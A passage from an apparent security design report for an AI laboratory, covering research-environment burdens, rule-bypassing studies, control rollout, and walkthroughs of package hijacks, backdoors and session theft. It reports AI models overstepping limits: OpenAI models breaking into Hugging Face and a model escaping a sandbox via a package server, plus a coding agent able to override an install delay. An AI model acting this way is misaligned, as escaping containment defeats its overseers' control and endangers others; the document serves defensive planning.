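The most detailed record is *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* (Iveson and Deary, 2019), which logs the problems one project met over 442 days in a secure room in Edinburgh. The researchers filled in seven forms to get specialist R packages, two more to get the packages' dependencies, and another because some packages didn't work with the installed version of the editor. On their own computer, they could have done the same with a few commands. Meanwhile, the time allowed for checking results rose from 5 working days to 10 for intermediate output, and from 15 to 20 for final output.

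Surveys suggest that these complaints are common, though they give less detail. UKRI's *Trusted Research Environment User Experience Survey (ESRC)* describes a ten-minute questionnaire for users of such environments in Britain. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) reports that, once users had access, they found the procedures for importing and exporting files the most unclear and bureaucratic part. They were also increasingly frustrated by the lack of computing power. However, most found the environment easy to navigate, and over 80 per cent valued the training.

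Gyimes's *SecureLab User Experience Survey* asked users of the UK Data Service's secure environment what to improve. They wanted faster processing, quicker access to data and a clearer list of what was already installed. The service responded with a local copy of the R packages, updated weekly, and a quicker import form. It also repaired its Nexus package server in spring 2024 after what it called a "long-lasting issue". A laboratory that depends on a mirror should record such faults as a burden on researchers as well as a technical problem.

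Operators report the same bottlenecks. For *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) held two-hour interviews with 22 of the 73 people they invited who run secure environments. None of the 22 thought software could yet replace people in checking exports, and only two used automated tools for it. Because checking takes staff time, some environments limit the number of exports or charge for frequent ones, and one allowed student projects only two exports. Operators also worried about the time it takes to import code by hand after each small change. An AI researcher may make dozens of such changes a day.

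Moving between environments also creates extra work. Williams, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *The challenges of replication*, repeated a health study in a second secure environment with the same staff and the original code. The statistical scripts ran unchanged, but the team first had to prepare data that came in a different form on a different system. They warn that a demanding calculation may run quickly in one environment and fail in another. An AI developer that separates everyday workspaces from machines near the model weights can avoid some of these problems by using the same base image and folder layout in both.

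The findings on packages and imports apply best to AI developers. They probably understate the problem, because the most popular program in the UK Data Service's environment is Stata, a statistics package that changes slowly, while AI researchers try new libraries all the time. Export delays matter less to a laboratory whose researchers can do most of their work inside the network. The longest delays hardly apply, because they come from lawyers and outside data owners, while an AI developer owns its data and can pay for more reviewers. Iveson and Deary, for example, were still waiting after 34 months for the census data they had requested.

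### Why people get around the rules

Kirlappos and colleagues analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. Nearly all the employees wanted to protect the company's information, and 108 described taking steps to do so, but many still broke the rules.

- 53 said that security measures had blocked their main work, and 43 had used unofficial ways around such blocks. One had learned to ask senders to change a file's extension so that it would get past the filter.
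- 47 said that following the rules slowed them down.
- 38 had devised their own solutions because technical support was slow. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts, including a new team member who waited about four months for access and received it shortly before leaving.
- 12 kept local copies of files because the remote connection was unreliable.

These counts include only people who brought something up in conversation, so the true numbers could be higher. The participants had answered a company newsletter, which may have attracted people with strong views on security.

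One interviewee carried two laptops because neither allowed all the work the job required. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that someone doing this may eventually carry only the laptop with the widest access and do everything on it. A laboratory that issues second laptops for experiments should check whether people still use them after a few months. If they don't, they may be running risky software on the laptops that can reach the cluster.

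Van Acken and colleagues surveyed 450 employees of a Dutch company with a staff of more than 5,000, and interviewed 32. In the type of work where unapproved software was most common, more than 60 per cent used it. The most common reason given in the interviews was that approved tools lacked a needed function. Of the 32 interviewees, 23 associated unapproved tools with data leaks, so ignorance of the danger was not the main cause. Employees could submit a program for approval but rarely did. One employee, who didn't know who worked in the IT department, said that approaching it meant entering "a negotiation you need to win".

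Few people in either study write software for a living. BetaNews' *83 percent of IT and engineering professionals bypass security controls* reports on a survey of 1,000 IT, security and engineering staff in North America, a group closer to AI researchers. The 83 per cent figure is hard to interpret because someone who broke one rule years ago may count the same as someone who breaks rules daily. The survey also came from Tailscale, which sells network access products and benefits if existing ones look bad.

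None of these figures predicts how many AI researchers would bypass a particular control. But the studies all found that people who understand the risk will still get around a rule that stops their work, and AI researchers have more technical skill than most. Arenas and colleagues consider themselves morally responsible for breaches that happen because researchers avoid the secure facilities.

### OpenAI's late changes

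OpenAI's account of August 2026 is the most direct evidence of the burden stricter controls place on an AI developer. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code. Engineers then went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Meeting the new standards caused the "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported.

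Only part of the delay came from the kind of infrastructure this design covers. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, mainly to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The other reason was its Astra model, whose release the pause could delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

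OpenAI does not give the number of workloads, hours or dollars involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much an earlier start would have saved. A hypothetical example shows where the saving would come from. Suppose the notional laboratory has 300 workloads, each takes five engineer hours to move, and the engineers together have 150 hours a week for the job.

300 × 5 hours ÷ 150 hours a week = 10 weeks

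Moving the workloads takes 1,500 hours of engineering, whether or not they keep running during the move. If the laboratory has to stop them all first, each workload also stands idle for five weeks on average.

Starting early also has a drawback, because a laboratory can build controls for the wrong threat. OpenAI decided only on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking skills, and its strictest rules depend on that judgement. Controls built a year earlier might have needed rebuilding. But a list of every workload, its owner and the connections it needs would have been useful under any rules, and it takes little effort to maintain.

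### A rollout order

Some controls break ordinary work unless others are already in place. The following order avoids most of that.

1. Collect the seven measures for four weeks without changing anything.
2. Point all installers at the mirror, and let the mirror supply everything and record it. Researchers should notice nothing except faster downloads. The log shows which packages they really use, and these become the first draft of the allowlist.
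3. Switch on the release delay and the rules for new packages.
4. Offer managed workspaces to volunteers. Once they start faster than people can set up a project on a laptop, make them the only way to reach the cluster.
5. Run the outbound filter for a month in a mode that records what it would block. Fix the jobs that would have failed, then start blocking. If this came before the mirror, nobody could install packages.
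6. Require trusted devices for sensitive systems, and move work near the weights to virtual desktops.

The laboratory should apply all the controls first to the machines that hold the weights. Few people use these machines, so it can sort out problems with each person directly.

A gradual rollout leaves some machines exposed. At OpenAI, malware reached two laptops that had not yet received a new setting. A laboratory can switch on the mirror's rules for everyone at once because they run on a server. For laptop settings, it can use device trust to enforce a deadline.

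Before each step, the laboratory should write down what result would make it reverse that step, such as a median package wait of more than a day. Otherwise the team that built the control will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### Exceptions that expire

Some researchers will have a good reason to break a rule, such as needing a dataset from a university server that isn't on the allowlist. A request for an exception should name one owner, the machines, the exact destination or package version, and the reason. A named person on a rota answers within half a working day, and the laboratory publishes how long answers actually take. This deals with two of the complaints in the studies, that people didn't know whom to ask and that nobody listened when they asked.

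Software should then end the exception on its expiry date, as at Google. The number of exceptions open at one time is roughly the number granted each week multiplied by the number of weeks each lasts. If the notional laboratory grants ten a week for two weeks each, about 20 are open at any time, and one person can review them all in a morning. If they never expire, 520 will be open after a year, and an attacker needs only one that gives access to something useful.

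The owner of an exception can renew it once by explaining why it is still needed. A second renewal request goes to the team that runs the control, which either changes the rule for everybody or finds the researcher another way to do the work. If 15 people have asked for access to the same university server, the server probably belongs on the allowlist.

### An emergency path

A training run may fail overnight because the filter blocks a licence server, when the person who normally approves exceptions is asleep. Without an official way to get help, an engineer with administrator rights may switch off the filter and forget to switch it back on. The laboratory can offer a safer way to get the run working again.

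1. The engineer states the problem and the smallest change that would fix it.
2. A second person on call approves the change from their own device. For machines near the weights, that person must come from the security team.
3. The system makes the change, alerts the security team and reverses it after four hours.
4. Someone reviews the case on the next working day and fixes the cause.

The path should never allow anyone to copy weights out, turn off logging or change the approval rule. Staff should practise the procedure every few months, because an approver whose security key has stopped working can't approve requests at night.

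The laboratory needs an equally quick way to stop work. At OpenAI, the most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The person on call therefore doesn't have to prove that something is wrong before stopping an expensive run. The rule will also stop some harmless runs, so the laboratory should include those pauses and the GPU-hours they waste when it measures the burden of its controls.

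## Testing the combined design against known intrusions

Each control works against the attack it was designed for. A laboratory that uses all of them also needs to know which intrusions would still succeed, and whether one stolen login could disable several controls at once.

The table shows the most that each control can do at each step of the intrusion chain. It assumes that origin checks include an automatic comparison of each wheel's file list with the project's repository, that the virtual desktop can reach the weights only through reviewed interfaces, and that device trust allows only approved programs on laptops with a high trust level.

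| Step | Mirror | Release delay | Origin checks | Ephemeral workspace | Virtual desktop | Outbound filtering | Device trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Stops | Stops | Stops | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Code execution | Detects | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Stops |
| Credential theft | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Stops | No effect |
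| Persistence | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | Detects | No effect |
| Movement to other systems | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect | Stops |
| Collection | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect |
| Removal of data | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows | No effect |

Some of these marks are open to dispute.

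- At delivery, the mirror stops packages with unapproved names, the delay stops releases that PyPI removes within a week, and origin checks stop uploads from outside a project's usual process. Outbound filtering stops installations that bypass the mirror. A malicious release can get past all four.
- The mirror's log shows which machines installed a bad version, but only after somebody has reported that version.
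- Device trust stops an unapproved program on a laptop. It doesn't stop a malicious Python package, because Python itself is an approved program.
- Short-lived tokens and device checks do not prevent the copying of a key. They make the copy less useful, so their marks appear under movement.
- A virtual desktop with ordinary read access to the weight files would have no effect on collection. The reviewed interfaces do the work there.
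- Outbound filtering refuses unknown addresses, but some data has to leave through permitted ones, so it only slows removal.

The three package controls act almost entirely at delivery, so an intruder who doesn't need a package never encounters them. Only one control acts at collection.

### A malicious release found within hours

The hijacked LiteLLM release of October 2026 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. Suppose a researcher at the notional laboratory asks for the newest LiteLLM at noon.

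1. Delivery. The mirror leaves out version 1.107.0, which is 20 minutes old, and supplies an older one. The intrusion ends here. If someone has exempted LiteLLM from the delay, the file comparison should catch the three added files, provided it covers the wheels. According to Singh, the source distribution left those files out, and the only trace of them was one added line in a build setting.
2. Code execution. If both checks fail, the malware runs as soon as Python starts, and nothing in the design prevents it.
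3. Credential theft. The malware tries to send the keys to an address that isn't on the allowlist. The filter refuses the connection and raises an alert. If the filter fails, the attacker has the keys within seconds.
4. Persistence. Rebuilding the workspace from a clean lock file removes the startup files and the background process. If the researcher's Python packages are on a persistent disk, the malware starts again the next morning.
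5. Movement. The attacker tries the stolen workspace token from another computer, and the access proxy refuses it. If the proxy fails, the token still expires within an hour. Until the session ends, though, the background process can use the token from inside the workspace, for example to submit a job to the cluster.
6. Collection and removal. The job can call only the reviewed interfaces to the weights. If one of them has a flaw, the limit on outgoing data is the last defence.

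The alert in the third step could come early. At 200 fetches a day, an infected workspace would appear about every seven minutes, so the laboratory would probably learn of the attack more than an hour before LiteLLM did. Jensen and Wang write that their company learned of it shortly before 13:00.

The background process is harder to filter than the first theft. Every hour it read the address of the attacker's server from a file on GitHub, a site most laboratories permit. The filter would allow that request but block the next one, to the attacker's server. An attacker who also put the new code on GitHub would get past a filter that checks only the site's name.

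This attacker may not have wanted model weights. Martin reports that whoever held the stolen Amazon logins used them to check which AI models the accounts could run. Jensen and Wang say the intruder in their systems looked mainly for keys to AI services.

In a case like this, the delay has more margin than any other control. It also works against attackers who publish again, as the agent-framework attacker did after about half an hour. A delay holds back both versions, while a mirror that blocked the first by its version number would have supplied the second.

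### A signed backdoor that stays hidden for months

For a harder test, suppose a trusted maintainer adds hostile code to the real repository of a library that reads datasets. The project's own workflow builds and signs the release. The code does nothing until it runs on the notional laboratory's network, and nobody notices it for six months. The xz backdoor is the nearest real case, although it went unnoticed for only five weeks.

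None of the package controls stops the backdoored library at delivery. The library is on the allowlist, and no one reports a problem during the one-week delay. Its signature is valid, its file list matches the repository, and a rebuild from source would reproduce the backdoor.

The ephemeral workspace also fails, although the table lists it as stopping persistence. It deletes the malicious library every evening, but the laboratory reinstalls the library every morning because it is in the lock file. The attacker therefore doesn't need to hide anything in the researcher's files.

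In a researcher's workspace, the backdoor still has to contact its operator, and the filter blocks any unapproved address. The design probably would not stop the backdoor from sending out source code and training techniques through a permitted site. To get the weights, it needs a route to the machines that hold them, which the short-lived tokens and reviewed interfaces make harder to find.

The position is much worse if the same library is installed on the machines that hold the weights. The backdoor then starts on the far side of the virtual desktop and the device checks, and it can read the files directly. Only the limit on outgoing data remains, and six months is a long time:

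180 days × 86,400 seconds = 15,552,000 seconds

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 15,552,000 seconds ≈ 514,000 bits a second

A limit of 1 megabit per second would therefore let the full model out, since that requires only about half that rate. A copy shrunk tenfold would need about 51,000 bits per second, roughly the speed of an old telephone modem, which might not trigger an alarm on total daily traffic.

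The much lower cap that RAND suggests, 400 kilobytes an hour, is low enough to work. It would release 1.7 gigabytes in six months, less than 2 per cent of the shrunken copy. If this cap failed as well, the attacker would get the model. Such a cap is practical only on machines that do very little besides running reviewed code, which is a good reason to keep those machines few and their package lists short.

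Once somebody discovers a backdoor, the laboratory needs records from the whole intrusion. King's College London's *CREATE Trusted Research Environment Security Model* sets a six-month retention period for login records. Under the same rule, a laboratory that discovered an eight-month intrusion would have no login records from the first two months. Storing these logs is cheap, so keeping them for several years would be better.

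### A session stolen from a laptop

In December 2022 an intruder got into CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other firms' software, without using a malicious package update. The table compares CircleCI's (2023) timeline of the intrusion with the notional laboratory's design.

| What the intruder did | Control that acts | If that control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ran malware on an engineer's laptop on 16 December, which the antivirus software missed | Device trust allows only approved programs | The malware can read the browser's cookies |
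| Copied the cookie of a session that had passed a second login factor, and used it elsewhere | The access proxy asks for a key held in the laptop's security chip | The intruder is logged in as the engineer |
| Reached production systems, because the engineer could create access tokens for them | No researcher's login can create credentials | New tokens may work even after the engineer's account is closed |
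| Explored the systems on 19 December | Access to weights needs a second person's approval | The intruder learns where the valuable files are |
| Took encryption keys from a running process | Reviewed interfaces keep other people's code off the machine | Encryption of the stored files no longer protects them |
| Removed customers' keys and tokens on 22 December | Outbound filtering limits destinations and volume | The data leaves at full speed |

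The mirror, the delay and the origin checks do nothing to stop an intruder who holds a user's session. Rebuilding the workspace does not help either, because the intruder can open the new one with the same session.

Device trust matters most, because the stolen cookie let the intruder skip the login. Device-bound browser sessions would help on outside websites, but Helme believes Report URI's service was among the first outside Google to use them in production, so many others are probably still exposed. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026), infostealer malware collects data that includes reusable session tokens for AI services.

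An intruder who keeps working through the infected laptop passes the device check. The virtual desktop then limits the theft to what the intruder can capture from the screen, and requiring a second person's approval protects the weights. Source code is still at risk because the researcher can open it without approval.

The CircleCI dates also test the volume limit. A customer gave CircleCI the first warning on 29 December, 13 days after the infection, and CircleCI closed the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the infection. A copy of the notional laboratory's model shrunk tenfold would take 9.3 days to leave at 1 megabit per second, so a laboratory as slow to notice as CircleCI would lose it.

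### Controls that fail together

The walkthroughs treat each control as a separate obstacle, but several of them may depend on the same account or machine.

| What the controls share | What fails together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror server | Allowlist, release delay and origin checks | Keep recorded hashes on another system, and put a separate firewall around the mirror |
| One cloud administrator | All seven controls, if that account can edit the mirror, workspace templates, firewall and device inventory | Use different accounts for each system, and require two people for rule changes |
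| The login service | Workspaces, virtual desktops, device trust and approvals by a second person | Make approvers sign with hardware keys that the login service cannot replace |
| The build service | Base images, shared caches, rebuilt packages and internal packages | Build machine images and packages on separate systems |

The October attack on LiteLLM involved three of these weaknesses. The owner's stolen token came from a login that had already passed the second factor, so GitHub did not require it again before sensitive changes. The intruder got the two engineers' tokens by running build workflows that collected them. The release required two people, but the system checked only for two tokens, so the intruder could both start and approve it.

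Running the allowlist, the delay and the origin checks on the same server can make them much less effective in combination. Suppose each misses one malicious release in ten, independently of the others. All three then miss one in 1,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the attacker controls the mirror and can switch off all three, the chance of missing a malicious release rises to about 11 in 1,000.

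0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

The chance of failure is now about 1.1 per cent, 11 times as high as before. Protecting the mirror would lower it, but improving any of the three checks would hardly change it. The checks' misses are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because a well-hidden backdoor gets past all three for the same reason.

### If a laboratory can afford only two controls

The best pair depends on the attacker.

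| Attacker | Two controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who hijack packages to collect keys | Release delay and outbound filtering | Stolen sessions, and backdoors that outlast the delay |
| Intruders who steal logins | Device trust and a virtual desktop | Malicious packages, and secrets small enough to read off a screen |
| A state that can hide a backdoor for months | A virtual desktop with reviewed interfaces, and outbound filtering with a very low cap | Training techniques, and any way in that doesn't involve software |

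A laboratory that doesn't know which attacker to plan for should start with the release delay and outbound filtering. Package hijacks were frequent in 2026, and a delay would have blocked most of the known ones. The filter acts at five of the seven steps. Without a mirror, the filter has to permit PyPI's download addresses, so a coding agent could override the delay by changing the installer's settings. The two controls also don't address movement or collection. Someone with a stolen key could still log in to the storage servers, so the laboratory should add device trust next.

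A laboratory whose model would interest a foreign government should instead protect the few machines that hold the weights before it improves anything on 200 laptops.

### Acceptance tests

A laboratory can check much of this without real malware. The tests below use harmless files, test accounts and servers that the laboratory owns.

| Test | Expected result | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
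| Install a harmless package that the laboratory has put on PyPI but not on its allowlist | The mirror refuses it and logs the request | An approved package installs |
| Approve that package, then publish a new version | Researchers get the old version for seven days | The new version installs on the eighth day |
| Leave marker files in the home directory, package cache and Python environment, including a .pth file that only prints a word | The next session contains none of them, and Python prints nothing | A notebook saved to Git is still there |
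| Connect from a workspace to an unapproved server | The connection fails, and an alert reaches the person on call within five minutes | An approved website opens |
| Look up a made-up name under a domain the laboratory owns | The lookup fails, and the domain's own server receives no query | Internal names work |
| Log in from an unregistered laptop with the correct password and second factor | The proxy refuses and records the account name | The same account works on a registered laptop |
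| Copy the test account's session cookie to the unregistered laptop | The proxy refuses it | The original session continues |
| Try to change a firewall rule from the mirror administrator's account | The system refuses and raises an alert | The firewall's own administrator can propose the change |

The last column is necessary because a disconnected network would pass all the tests that only check whether access is blocked. The Alan Turing Institute pairs some of its checks in the same way. On a Tier 3 project, the tester installs a package that is on the allowlist, then confirms that installing one that isn't fails. The tester also tries to connect with correct login details from an approved internet address and then from an unapproved one. The institute asks for a screenshot as evidence for many of the checks. Its checklist has no test for leftover files or alerts, so a laboratory would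 have to add those.

A program can run most of these tests every night and after every settings change. Some alert tests should be unannounced, because they also check whether a person reads the alert and acts on it. If a test fails on a machine near the weights, the laboratory should close that machine's connections until it finds the cause.

### Published assessments

The Alan Turing Institute has published an assessment of its own Data Safe Haven against SATRE, a British specification for secure research environments, scoring each item 0, 1 or 2. It gives itself 2 for blocking the clipboard, for restricting outbound connections and for its package servers. It gives itself 0 on both items about monitoring for misconfiguration, saying that it does not actively check for this, although unexpected connections would show up in the firewall's logs. Nightly tests would fill that gap. Because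 the institute scored itself, the results are weaker evidence than an attempt by outsiders to break in.

King's College London reports regular penetration tests by third parties, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Another laboratory can't learn from this which attacks worked. Operators have reasons to be discreet about such details. In Kavianpour and colleagues' interview study of operators' security measures, all 20 operators took part under a non-disclosure agreement.

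In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a model got out of a comparable environment through the package server. A test that tried only direct connections from the sandbox would have missed this route. The laboratory should therefore repeat the connection test from the mirror and from every other server with its own permitted route to the outside.
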